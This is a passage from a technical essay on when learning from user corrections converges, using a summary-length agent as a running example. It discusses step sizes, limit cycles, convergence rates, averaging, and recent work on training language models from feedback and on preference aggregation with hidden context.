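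Noise does not move the agent away from 150 words in the same way, because 150 is a stable rest point and corrections after a small departure lead back to it. To escape, the agent would need enough noise to shift the draft 70 words, to 220, against those corrections. With steps of 1/n, all the noise after the hundredth edit adds up to a shift with a standard deviation of only 3 words. The squares of these steps have a finite sum, which lets an agent settle at 300 words but also keeps this one at 150. With a constant step, the noise would never die out, and the agent would eventually cross 220. But at a step of 0.1, the usual diffusion estimate is that crossing would take on the order of a hundred million edits, and the agent could later cross back.

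An expected correction can also touch zero without changing sign. Suppose the user tends to lengthen every draft below 300 words, except that a draft of exactly 220 looks complete and its expected correction is zero. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* (1991) shows that an urn process can converge to such a point if a certain slope is below 1/2, but not if it is above 1/2. In the summary example with steps of 1/n, the slope is the share of the gap to 220 that the user closes when a draft is just short of it. The gap shrinks like n to the power of minus that share, and the effect of the remaining noise shrinks like 1/√n. If she closes more than half of the gap, the noise soon outweighs it and carries the drafts past 220, after which they grow to 300. If she is less thorough and closes less than half, the drafts can creep towards 220 for ever and never reach 300.

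### Corrections that lead round in a circle

With one dial, a continuous expected correction, and bounded drafts, the agent always approaches the rest points. It cannot circle, because that would require moving both up and down through the same lengths, and the expected correction at each length has only one direction. With two dials, it could circle without retracing its path.

Suppose the second dial sets how technical the summary is. Let u be the surplus length relative to the user's target, in tens of words, and v the surplus technicality, in points scaled so that one point matters to her as much as ten words. Suppose her expected correction is (v, −u). It is the same size as the error (u, v) and at right angles to it, since u·v + v·(−u) = 0.

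Such a user fixes one quality while making the other worse. When a draft is too long and too technical, she replaces jargon with explanations, which makes it simpler but even longer. When it is too long and too simple, she cuts the remaining technical passages, which makes it shorter but even simpler. When it is too short and too simple, she replaces explanations with technical terms, which makes it more technical but even shorter. When it is too short and too technical, she adds technical detail, which makes it longer but even more technical.

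Without noise, a first draft that is 30 words too long and exactly as technical as she wants has an error of (3, 0). With steps of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the next three errors are (3, −3), (1.5, −4.5) and (0, −5). After three edits the length is right, but the draft is 5 points less technical than she wants, and its distance from the target has grown from 3 to 5.

By Pythagoras, each step at right angles to the error multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 1/n². The product of these factors over all n is sinh(π)/π, or about 3.68, so the distance grows by a factor of about 1.92, from 3 towards 5.75, or about 58 words. The n-th step also turns the error through an angle of arctan(1/n). These angles sum to infinity, so the agent circles the target forever. Smaller steps would reduce the growth, but no step sizes could bring the drafts closer to the target, because every step at right angles to the error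 increases the distance.

The user would hardly notice the circling. The first full turn takes about 396 edits, and the second is complete only after about 212,000. By the 400th edit, each correction changes the next draft by the equivalent of about a seventh of a word, so the agent seems to have converged, but her corrections still amount to about 58 words each. A designer who plots only the changes in the policy will miss the problem, which is visible in the size of the corrections.

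This case violates only the pointing condition of the modern theorem. Its single rest point is exactly what the user prefers. In the squared-distance proof, the progress term is zero at every step. Robbins and Siegmund's theorem still applies, so the squared distance converges, but to 3.68 times its starting value. Random noise would change the final radius but would not stop the rotation.

An exact right angle is a borderline case. If the corrections also closed a fixed fraction of the gap, however small, the pointing condition would hold and the agent would spiral in. Other loops persist when the corrections change slightly. Suppose the user greatly improves bad drafts but makes nearly right ones slightly worse. If her corrections also have a sideways component as before, the agent approaches a closed loop from either side, and a small change in her habits shifts the loop without removing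 it. Pemantle's survey traces the earliest natural example of such a limit cycle to Benaïm (1997), in *Vertex-Reinforced Random Walks and a Conjecture of Pemantle*, which concerns a walker whose next move depends on how often it has visited each place. According to the survey, paths can also pass from one rest point to another or become chaotic when there is more than one dial.

### How one person's corrections can conflict

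Whether loops are possible depends largely on whether the corrections all raise the same score. Suppose some function rates every draft, and the expected correction always points in the direction in which the rating rises fastest. The rating then increases along every path of the differential equation, so no path can return to its starting point, where the rating was lower. The 150-word trap is still possible with a single score. The user who edits locally behaves as if her score had two peaks, and her corrections lead up the nearer one.

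*Cyclic preferences* violate the assumption of a single score. They can arise when a user compares summaries on brevity, clarity and completeness, and chooses whichever is better on two of the three.

| Draft | Brevity | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| C | Middle | Worst | Best |

She replaces draft A with B, B with C, and C with A. Each choice follows a sensible rule, but she prefers none of the drafts to both of the others. If these are the only options, she has no target, so the agent has nothing to converge to. But an agent can also circle when its user has a definite target, as in the example with two dials, where the user overlooks the side effects of her edits.

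Corrections can each improve the score on their own task even if the average correction doesn't improve the average score. Borkar points out that if the distribution of the random influences depends on the learner's setting, the average of the gradients generally differs from the gradient of the average. For example, the user may give the agent longer reports to summarize once its drafts get longer. Each edit then improves the summary of that report, but the expected correction need not increase her average satisfaction.

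Corrections can also conflict when reviewers alternate. If one wants 200 words and the other 400, and both make full edits, the drafts converge to 300 words, which neither wants. The same can happen when designers pool many users or contexts. Even reviewers who share a target can move the agent away from it. Suppose a draft is 10 words too long and one point too technical. The first reviewer cuts 10 words of explanation, which makes the text 1.5 points more technical. The second adds 15 words of explanation to make it one point less technical. On average, each edit adds 2.5 words and makes the text a quarter of a point more technical. If the side effects were a third as large, the average edit would bring both qualities closer to the target.

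Strictly speaking, reviewers who take turns also violate stationarity, since the correction depends on whose turn it is. Borkar's version of the theorem allows for this by adding a random state that can influence the corrections. The state's next value depends on its present value and the current setting. The differential equation then uses the corrections averaged over the state's long-run distribution, so two alternating reviewers each get half the weight.

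The order of a single person's edits can also matter. Suppose that on some days she cuts a draft to 300 words and then adds 40 words of explanation, ending at 340. On other days she adds the explanation first and then cuts to 300. If both orders are equally likely, her edited drafts average 320 words, and the agent settles there. Varying the order adds noise and also moves the rest point 20 words from where either fixed order would put it.

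Events early in the run can have a more lasting effect. Suppose the user decides, based on the first three documents, whether the agent is for briefings or full reports, and then edits every later draft to 200 words for briefings or 400 for reports. The average across many users may be 300 words, but no single agent converges to that length. Borkar's paper covers such cases, in which the long-run behaviour of the random influences depends on the distant past. Early events then determine which of several differential equations the agent follows.

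### How much error the pointing condition allows

To separate the kinds of error, write each correction as

c(n) = (θ − x(n)) + b(x(n)) + noise,

where the first term is the correction that would reach the target exactly, b(x) is the systematic error at setting x, and the noise averages zero given the past. Typing slips and variations in mood belong to the noise if they are as likely to lengthen a draft as to shorten it, and their effect on the drafts disappears as the steps shrink. The systematic error remains in the expected correction however many edits the agent receives.

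A systematic error can move the rest point, as the user's misleading word counter moved it to 270 words, or remove it altogether. Suppose she adds a 20-word disclaimer to every draft and never cuts more than 15 words. The expected correction is then at least +5 words at every length. With steps of 1/n, drafts that are already too long gain about 37 words over the first 1,000 edits and about 35 more by the millionth. They keep growing without limit, even though the corrections are small and the step sizes satisfy both conditions.

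Defenders of the convergence claim can reply that the pointing condition requires far less than error-free correction. With one dial, it holds whenever the systematic error in the wrong direction is smaller than the gap to the target. When a 200-word draft is 100 words too short, the condition holds even if she adds only one word on average. She can also overcorrect, turning 290-word drafts into 320-word ones, because the shrinking steps damp the overshoot. If she clicks instead of editing, she only needs to press the correct button slightly more often than the wrong one. With several dials, the expected correction can differ from the target's direction by any angle below 90 degrees.

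This is a good reason to think that convergence does not require a careful or skilful user. The assumption is less strict than some others in the field. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) assumes that adopting the whole expected correction would bring any two settings closer together by at least a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.9 and the user prefers 300 words, the edited version of a 200-word draft must average between 210 and 390 words. This allows an error of 90 words but excludes a user who turns 290 words into 320.

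If the systematic error never exceeds some fixed size and the user otherwise corrects the whole gap, the agent ends up within that distance of the target. Correcting only part of the gap makes the result worse. Suppose the user wants 300 words, but she closes only a quarter of each gap and adds 10 words out of habit. The two effects cancel at 340 words, so the 10-word habit makes the drafts 40 words too long.

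Liu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in their paper extending Robbins and Siegmund's theorem. Suppose each step removes on average at least a share αa(n) of the squared distance and adds at most ξa(n). The original theorem requires the additions to have a finite sum, which these do not. But the squared distance still approaches the range from 0 to ξ/α if no single step changes it too abruptly. For the user with the 10-word habit, α can be 1/4 and ξ can be 400 once the steps are small. The bound on the squared distance is then 1,600, which corresponds to a distance of 40 words and agrees with the direct calculation.

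Learning converges to the target only if the systematic error in the corrections is zero at the target. The permitted error shrinks with the gap. If the target is 300 words, the error must be under 100 words for a 200-word draft, under 10 for a 290-word draft, and under 2 for a 298-word draft. The pointing condition is therefore easier to satisfy for drafts that are obviously wrong than for nearly right ones, where a word counter that includes the heading, or a habit of adding a closing sentence, can cause an error larger than the remaining gap.

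## How many corrections convergence takes

A careless user who closes only 1 per cent of each gap, adding one word to a 200-word draft when she wants 300, still satisfies the pointing condition. If her edits have no noise and the agent uses steps of 1/n, the drafts converge to 300 words, but after 10,000 edits they are still 91 words too short. Halving the initial error takes about 10^30 edits.

The theorem does not rule this out, because a limit does not depend on any finite part of a sequence. If someone replaced the first million drafts with arbitrary ones, the limit would be the same. No fixed number of edits is enough for every user, either. For any number, a user who closes a small enough share of each gap will meet all the conditions and still leave most of the initial error in place after that many edits. Liu and colleagues point out that proofs by the differential-equation method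 typically establish convergence without a rate. Getting a rate requires an assumption about how strongly the user corrects drafts that are already close to her target.

### The rate for steps of a/n

Assume that near the target the expected correction is μ(θ − x), where μ is the share of the gap that an average edit closes. The slope of the expected correction in x is then −μ. Full edits have μ = 1, and the careless user above has μ = 0.01.

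With a step size of a/n, the n-th edit multiplies the average gap by 1 − aμ/n. The product of the first n factors is roughly proportional to exp(−aμ(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)). The sum in the exponent grows like the natural logarithm of n, so the initial error decays in proportion to n^(−aμ).

Noise adds an error of its own. Write V(n) for the variance of the n-th draft's length and σ² for the variance of the corrections. Then

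V(n+1) = (1 − aμ/n)²V(n) + a²σ²/n².

For large n, V(n) = C/n solves this equation to leading order if C = a²σ²/(2aμ − 1), which is positive only if 2aμ > 1. The typical error from noise then shrinks like 1/√n, and the initial error shrinks faster. If 2aμ < 1, the initial error and the effects of early noise both shrink like n^(−aμ), which is slower than 1/√n. An ordinary user can be at the boundary between these cases. For example, someone who fully edits half of the drafts, chosen at random, and sends the others on unchanged has μ = 1/2, so 2aμ is exactly 1 with steps of 1/n.

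Suppose a user closes a fifth of each gap (μ = 0.2), the agent's steps are 1/n, and there is no noise. After 16 corrections, the number of times people overrode one deployed system in a year, about 49 per cent of the initial error remains. After 1,000 corrections 22 per cent remains, and after a billion, which would take about 270,000 years at ten summaries a day, 1.4 per cent remains. An agent that started at 200 words would be writing drafts of 251, 278 and 298.6 words at these three points. Each halving of the error takes 32 times as many edits as the one before.

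Arkadi Nemirovski and colleagues published essentially this example in 2009 as a warning about steps of 1/n. They minimized x²/10 without noise, starting from x = 1. The slope is x/5, so μ is again 0.2, and the error is still above 1 per cent after a billion steps. The steps are five times too small, and steps of 5/n would reach the minimum exactly on the first step.

Convergence is slow here because the method guards against noise, which this example doesn't contain. A constant step of 1 would close a fifth of the remaining gap with each edit and leave 3 per cent of the original gap after 16 edits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a similar slowdown in reinforcement learning. Dynamic programming, which calculates averages from a known model of the environment, converges geometrically, so each round shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor. Methods that learn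 from sampled outcomes have only sublinear guarantees, which means each further digit of accuracy takes more work than the last.

An obvious remedy is a larger a. The constant C is smallest at a = 1/μ, where it equals σ²/μ². If the user with μ = 0.2 also scatters by 30 words, steps of 5/n give a typical error of 150/√n words, or 15 words after 100 edits and 5 words after 900. But the designer has to know μ, and guessing too high or too low can cause large errors. If she chooses 5/n and the user turns out to make full edits, the agent multiplies the first correction of +100 by five and writes 700 words. It then multiplies the next correction of −400 by two and a half, giving a target of minus 300 words. Limits on length would prevent a negative target, but the agent would still overreact to corrections.

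Liu and colleagues prove a much more general version of the rate. They assume that the gap between any two settings shrinks by a factor κ, which is 1 − μ for one dial and a straight-line correction. With steps of a/(n + 1), the squared error goes to zero faster than n^(−ζ) for every ζ below both 1 and 2(1 − κ)a. For μ = 0.2 and a = 1, this holds for every ζ below 0.4, which matches the direct calculation. The theorem also allows noise that follows a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, as it might for the user with busy and quiet weeks. If busy spells last longer, the exponent stays the same, although the error at a given n may well be larger.

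### Averaging the drafts

David Ruppert and Boris Polyak independently proposed a remedy that does not require the designer to know μ. The agent uses steps that shrink more slowly than 1/n, such as n^(−3/4), and separately keeps a running average of its draft lengths. The larger steps remove the initial error sooner, and averaging cancels much of the extra noise they add. Under standard assumptions, the average eventually has a typical error of σ/(μ√n), the same as with perfectly tuned steps of 1/(μn).

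The larger steps help considerably when the user closes a fifth of each gap. Without noise, 38 per cent of the initial error remains in the latest draft after 16 edits. After 1,000 edits, 2 per cent remains, compared with 22 per cent for steps of 1/n. Liu and colleagues' theorem also covers steps proportional to n^(−η), with η between 1/2 and 1. The squared error of the latest draft then shrinks to zero faster than n^(−ζ) for every ζ below 2η − 1, and the exponent no longer depends on how thorough the user is. This result still describes only the limit, so it doesn't give a number of edits after which the error must be small.

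With few corrections, averaging can increase the error because the average includes all the early, bad drafts. After 1,000 noise-free edits, the average is about 7 words short of the target, while the latest draft is only 2 words short. Even if the edits scatter by 30 words, the latest draft is typically still closer at that point. The designer could leave out the early drafts, but when to start averaging depends on how fast the initial error disappears, which again depends on μ.

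Averaging doesn't make weak corrections any stronger, either. With a typical error of 150/√n, this user still has to make about 900 edits before the average is within about 5 words of her target, even if the initial error has gone by then. A user who makes full edits needs only 36. To keep learning this way, the agent also has to show her drafts made with the unaveraged settings, since those are the settings at which it needs corrections. She would benefit from the average only when the agent started using it for her summaries.

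### Runs that end

Real training runs are finite, and the Robbins-Monro step-size conditions place no constraint on a finite run. An agent that used 1,000 step sizes last year, whatever their values, can still satisfy both conditions by continuing with 1/1,001, 1/1,002 and so on. If it continues with a constant step instead, the whole sequence violates the condition on the squares, and if it stops learning, the sequence violates the condition on the sum. The first 1,000 steps and the drafts they produced are the same in all three cases.

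The convergence conditions don't show which step schedule works better either. In the economics survey's numerical test, a constant step and steps of 1/n² each violated one condition, but the constant step left a far smaller error. For a finite run, a better guide is the sum of the steps multiplied by μ. When the steps are small, the remaining share of the initial error is about exp(−μ × sum), so the sum has to reach about 3/μ to leave 5 per cent, or 15 when μ = 0.2. At that μ, steps of 1/n need about 1.5 million edits to leave 5 per cent, while a constant step of 0.1 needs about 150. The constant step leaves the drafts scattering by 15 words, which a designer can reduce by shrinking the steps towards the end of the run.

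Engineers who train language models on user feedback choose schedules in this practical way. A recent method comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. It uses the messages people send after reading a response, such as a request for a shorter version. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. After the user's follow-up, the program shows the model the same conversation with the follow-up included and recalculates the probability of every token in the original response. Each token y(i) then gets the score

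A(i) = log [π(y(i) | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y(i) | x, earlier tokens)],

where π is the model's probability, x the conversation and o the follow-up. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the user asks for a shorter summary, the tokens of a long digression should get negative scores.

These scores serve as the correction, but the user does not supply them directly. They depend on how the model interprets her message, so the point where the average update is zero depends on both the user and the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the method can be interpreted as maximizing the user's hidden reward if she chooses her messages according to that reward and the model revises its probabilities like an ideal Bayesian reasoner. They call these assumptions idealized.

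Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 follow-ups. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the responses in those conversations, so the users never corrected the model being trained. Stochastic approximation requires the n-th correction to respond to the n-th proposal. Suppose a user who prefers 300-word summaries lengthens another agent's 200-word drafts. If a summary agent simply added those corrections to its own length, its summaries would keep growing past 300 words. The method avoids this error because it recalculates the scores with the model being trained, but Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that training on logged responses gives a biased version of their objective.

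Training on those conversations raised the win rate of one model, Qwen3-8B, on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. In another experiment, a second language model played a user who wanted concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time, and after 200, more than 95 per cent. That is fast improvement, but neither result shows convergence, because a win rate doesn't measure how far the model's output is from what the user wants. If the user wants 300 words and the original model writes 200, a 250-word draft would win every comparison on length but still be 50 words short.

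*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts feedback before training on it. The system splits each follow-up into separate points and compares each point with the original task. A requirement that every valid answer must meet is a "Fix", an optional refinement is a "Spec", and anything that gives no reliable direction is a "Null". For example, a user asks for a summary of a report in at most 300 words, then replies that the draft has 340, that she would like bullet points, and that she also needs a poem. The length is a Fix, the bullet points are a Spec and the poem is a Null. In feedback from 15,000 real interactions, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4 per cent of the points as Fixes, 42.9 per cent as Specs and 37.7 per cent as Nulls.

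A set of added weights called the Generalist learns only from Fixes, by minimizing

KL(p_G ‖ p_H) + 0.5 KL(p_G ‖ p_B).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. p_G is the Generalist's distribution over the next token, p_H is the original model's distribution given the Fixes, and p_B is the original model's distribution without them. A second set of weights, the Specialist, learns from Specs when to suggest a refinement and when to leave a response alone. Nulls cause no positive update.

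The p_B term keeps the Generalist close to the original model, which also changes where training converges. For a single prompt, the distribution that minimizes the sum is proportional to p_H^(2/3) × p_B^(1/3). For example, if draft lengths are normally distributed with the same spread under both distributions, centred on 200 words for p_B and 300 for p_H, the minimizing distribution is centred on 267 words. More passes over the same feedback would bring the drafts closer to 267 words, not 300.

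The table gives the size of each run. The number of updates in each run follows from the amount of data and the batch size, assuming each batch consists of single interactions.

| Training run | Feedback | Learning rate | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, logged conversations | About 50,000 interactions, used twice | Peak of 2 × 10⁻⁶, then a cosine-shaped decline | About 3,100 |
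| Kleine Buening and colleagues, simulated user | 200 interactions, used once | Constant 5 × 10⁻⁶ | About 12 |
| Li and colleagues, Generalist | At most 15,000 interactions, used twice | 2 × 10⁻⁵, with the schedule in the released configuration files | At most 470 |

In the first of these runs, the learning rates add up to about 0.003. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales each update so that a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate. All the follow-ups together can therefore change a weight by roughly 0.003. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried four learning rates on one model and used the one that performed best for all the runs, without considering the Robbins-Monro conditions.

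Results with simulated users probably overstate how fast a system would learn from real ones. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, diagnostic, specific and actionable. Feedback from simulated users met all four criteria in 97.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 50.4 per cent for real users. The difference was nearly as large when they compared the same kinds of task. In the summary example, if half of the edits contained no usable information, μ would fall by half.

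### Corrections stored as text

Some agents learn without changing any weights. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that analyse an engineering component from a photograph. In the demonstration, they estimated the dimensions of a steel bracket, simulated the stresses in it and wrote a report. After such an analysis, an engineer measures the real component and marks the errors. For each error, the program adds a rule to the responsible agent's memory to prefer the measured value over its own estimate for similar inputs. If the same theme recurs, the program also adds an instruction to the agent's system prompt, the standing text that precedes every task.

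Such an agent has no obvious step size. Suppose the summary agent stores each edited length as a note and reads all the notes before writing. If it writes to the average of the noted lengths, its step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the theorem applies. If it follows only the latest note, its step size is always 1 and its drafts never stop scattering by the full 30 words. If it follows only the first note, its step size is 1 and then always 0, and it never recovers from an unusual first edit. The stored notes are identical in all three cases, so the designer has to measure the step size from the model's behaviour, for example by adding one note and seeing how much the next drafts change on average. The step size may also differ between contexts, since a note about reports may have no effect on emails.

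Memory also limits how many corrections the agents can use. The model behind Wilke's agents can read about a million tokens at once. At 50 tokens per rule, it can fit at most 20,000 rules, and the program adds rules but never removes them. Wilke suggests that engineers could train the model's weights once corrections fill the available space. He demonstrates one round of correction and says he neither claims nor shows convergence over further rounds.

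Khanal, Ranade and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Diffusion*, claim convergence for a system that edits prompts. One language model generates structured records, such as entries for a hotel database. A second criticizes them using automatic quality scores, and a third rewrites the prompt in response. No person gives feedback. Khanal and colleagues state a theorem that the prompt converges to the one with the highest expected reward, and their proof cites Robbins-Monro stochastic approximation.

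The theorem requires prompts to behave like points in space, so that making a small edit ΔP to a prompt P gives approximately P + ΔP. But one of the improvements in the paper's example is an instruction to write "?" in unknown fields, and there is no way to add a tenth of that instruction. A small change in wording can also have a large effect, as when deleting one character turns "300 words" into "30 words".

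The other assumptions resemble those about the user in the correction loop. The expected reward must have a single peak with enough curvature near the best prompt, which rules out a trap like the 150-word rest point. The average edit must also move the prompt in a direction that increases expected reward, which is a form of the pointing condition. Khanal and colleagues assume both and test neither on actual prompts. Even if both held, the process would converge to the prompt that the automatic judge scores highest, which may not be the one a person prefers.

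The proof also has a gap in its treatment of noise. Khanal and colleagues assume that the average edit is proportional to a step size η and that the random part of each edit has a variance of at most σ². But their final inequality contains η²σ² instead of σ², which requires the random part to shrink along with the step, and their assumptions don't imply that. If a summary agent made ever smaller planned changes but kept making random changes of 30 words, it would never settle. The argument would work if the model that rewrites the prompt made both its planned and its random changes smaller over time, but nothing in the method ensures this.

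In practice, the loop stops when the judge has no more useful criticism, usually within five rounds. The theorem guarantees convergence to the best prompt only as η approaches zero over an unlimited number of rounds.

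## Corrections that cancel out on average

Suppose the user summarizes emails and reports equally often, in random order, and wants 100 words for an email and 500 for a report. The agent has a single length setting for both. A draft of x words then has the expected correction

h(x) = ½(100 − x) + ½(500 − x) = 300 − x,

which is the same function as for a user who wants 300 words every time. Her edits meet every condition of the modern theorem. The difference between emails and reports counts as noise, because it averages zero given the past. With steps of 1/n, the typical error after 100 edits is 20 words instead of 3, but the drafts still converge to 300. Once they do, every draft is wrong by 200 words. She cuts 200 words from each email summary and adds 200 to each report summary for as long as she uses the agent.

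Convergence doesn't even save her any work. Her average edit is 200 words at every length between 100 and 500 words, because any change in length that reduces her editing on emails adds the same amount on reports. An agent that always wrote 100 words would cause the same amount of editing and get half of the drafts exactly right. The average squared correction does fall, from 80,000 at either end of the range to 40,000 at 300 words.

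The rest point also depends on her workload. If reports rise to 80 per cent of her documents, it moves to 420 words. Her email summaries become 120 words longer, although her preference for them hasn't changed.

### What the policy can represent

The designer can let the draft length depend on the document. Let φ(s) be a list of numbers that describe document s, called its features, and let the agent write w·φ(s) words, where w is a list of adjustable weights. After a correction c, the agent changes the weights by

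w ← w + a(n)cφ(s).

At a rest point the average update is zero, so

E[φ(s)c] = 0.

If one of the features is always 1, this equation implies that the corrections average zero and are uncorrelated with every other feature. The errors left over from fitting a regression line have the same properties, and they can be arbitrarily large.

Adding a feature that is 1 for reports and 0 for emails solves the user's problem, because corrections must then average zero on each type separately. Drafts converge to 500 words for reports and 100 for emails. But a feature helps only if the policy can use it in the right way. Suppose documents of 10, 20 and 30 pages are equally common, and the user wants 200, 500 and 200 words for them, because the longest ones are mostly appendices. The agent is given the page count, which fully determines the length she wants, but its policy can only make draft length a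 linear function of page count. The best such policy writes 300 words for every document. The corrections are then −100, +200 and −100 words, and both their mean and their correlation with page count are zero. Adding the square of the page count as a feature would eliminate these corrections.

The same equation holds for a neural network, where φ is the rate at which the output changes as each weight changes. A large network can separate many more kinds of document than two or three hand-made features can, but it can't separate two documents that look identical in its input.

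### Corrections that the robot's features cannot explain

When the agent can't adjust a feature the user cares about, the result can be worse than some corrections cancelling out. Suppose the user likes 300-word drafts but finds the agent's drafts full of jargon, and the agent controls only length. Each time she replaces jargon with explanations, she adds about 40 words, so the agent makes the next draft longer and leaves the jargon in.

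*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with a robot arm that carries cups. The robot chooses its path by a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's distance from the table. When a person pushes the arm, the usual method estimates the path the person seems to want and changes each weight in proportion to how much that feature differs between this path and the robot's own. This assumes that every push is meant to correct a feature the robot already has. For example, a person may turn the cup upright when the robot has no feature for the cup's angle. Turning the cup also moves the arm slightly towards or away from the table, so the robot changes its weight on table distance, which the person never meant to correct.

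Their remedy is to estimate how well the robot's features explain each push. The program calculates u*, the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down, so the two pushes are nearly equal and β is large. A mostly sideways push may also lower the cup, but inefficiently, so β is small and the person probably wanted something else. Using data from people whose instructions the researchers knew, the program converts β into a probability that the robot's features explain the push. The lower this probability, the more the program scales down the update.

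Twelve participants then tried both methods on four tasks without knowing how either worked. They corrected the cup's height above the table in two tasks and its angle in the other two, and in one task of each pair the robot lacked the relevant feature. The researchers showed everyone the desired path beforehand so that they could measure regret, the difference in features between that path and the robot's. When the robot lacked the feature, regret was significantly lower with the new method (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991), although a small one could easily go undetected with 12 people. Participants also reported fewer unintended changes. They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong preference but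 doesn't teach it the right one.

The method can also miss the problem. In a related experiment, Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate paths that kept the cup away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from a person. Some paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of them, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. A richer set of features makes such mistakes harder to detect, since a wrong explanation is more likely to fit any single correction.

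A summary agent could apply the same idea. Someone who wants 300 words, with a scatter of 30, is extremely unlikely to edit a summary to 200 words, and no other single length explains both her email edits and her report edits. The agent would therefore have low confidence in every length, from which the designer could infer that something is missing. Ignoring the poorly explained edits would not help here, because the drafts would stay at their starting length. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification, which suits this case better.

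### The form of the correction selects the statistic

Now suppose three people share the agent and use it equally often. Two want 100 words and one wants 400. If they make full edits, the expected correction is 200 − x, and the drafts converge to the mean, 200 words, which nobody wants. At that length, the first two users each cut 100 words every time and the third adds 200.

If the same people click "longer" or "shorter" instead, the drafts converge to the median, 100 words, because two of the three click "shorter" at any length between 100 and 400. Those two are then satisfied, but the drafts are always 300 words too short for the third. He would have no more influence if he wanted 1,000 words. With full edits, however, he could get the 400 words he wants by exaggerating and extending every draft to 1,000, which would raise the mean to 400.

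The mean minimizes the average squared correction and the median minimizes the average size of the correction, so neither outcome is a failure of learning. A designer who chooses between a button and a text box is also choosing between these two outcomes.

Language-model developers more often ask people to compare two responses. People's answers may depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the model that learns from them. A user's identity is hidden context if the designer pools everyone's answers. Other examples are the day of the week and the criterion a person had in mind. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when the data have hidden context, the standard method of learning from comparisons ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer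 a response to the alternatives. By contrast, fitting numerical ratings by least squares ranks responses by their average rating.

The Borda count depends on which alternatives people see. Suppose the three users compare drafts of 100, 200 and 400 words, and each prefers whichever is closer to the length they want. The 100-word draft wins two thirds of its comparisons, the 200-word draft half, and the 400-word draft a third. Now add drafts of 450, 500 and 550 words. All three users prefer 400 words to any of these, so the 400-word draft wins 73 per cent of its comparisons. The 100-word draft still wins 67 per cent, because the third user would rather have 550 words than 100. The agent therefore learns to write 400 words instead of 100, although no user's preferences have changed.

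Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly and harms a minority badly. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. They also note that under a Borda count people can gain by misreporting their preferences, as the third user can with full edits.

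Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended this result to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one of their examples, one type of user strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but the method ranks medium summaries first, even though they win only about 50.3 per cent of their comparisons against either alternative. They found similar disagreements in survey data. When 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle, the Borda count's top answer was only the second or third choice of every political group, and a modest change in how often each alternative appeared changed the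 winner.

Knowing more about who gave each answer helps, but only to a degree. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of comparisons from the same user are enough for an approximate correction. When every type of user answers every comparison, their method can find the policy with the highest average reward, but only by discarding every comparison on which the types disagree. They prove that no direct method that uses the discarded data is guaranteed to find that policy.

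### Three things that matching can mean

So far, matching the user's preferences has meant producing the right output in each context. A designer might accept a weaker standard, that outputs match the user's preferences on average. The single-length agent meets this standard because its drafts and the user's edited versions both average 300 words.

A third possibility is that the agent learns to reproduce the distribution of people's choices. For the user with emails and reports, it could write 100 words half of the time and 500 the other half, regardless of the document. A histogram of its draft lengths would then match a histogram of the lengths of her edited versions. But half of the drafts would be 400 words too long or too short, so her average edit would still be 200 words.

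Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference matching" in this distributional sense. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people will choose. Under the usual assumption, people choose response y over y′ with probability e^r(y)/(e^r(y) + e^r(y′)), where r is the reward. Training then shifts the language model towards responses with high rewards. Xiao and colleagues call a policy π preference matching if it gives each response the probability

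π(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′),

where the sum covers all possible responses. If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, such a model gives that answer 51 per cent of the time.

A model that simply maximizes reward would give it every time. Standard RLHF reduces this tendency by subtracting a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model, which is usually the model before this stage of training. The best policy is then proportional to

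π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β).

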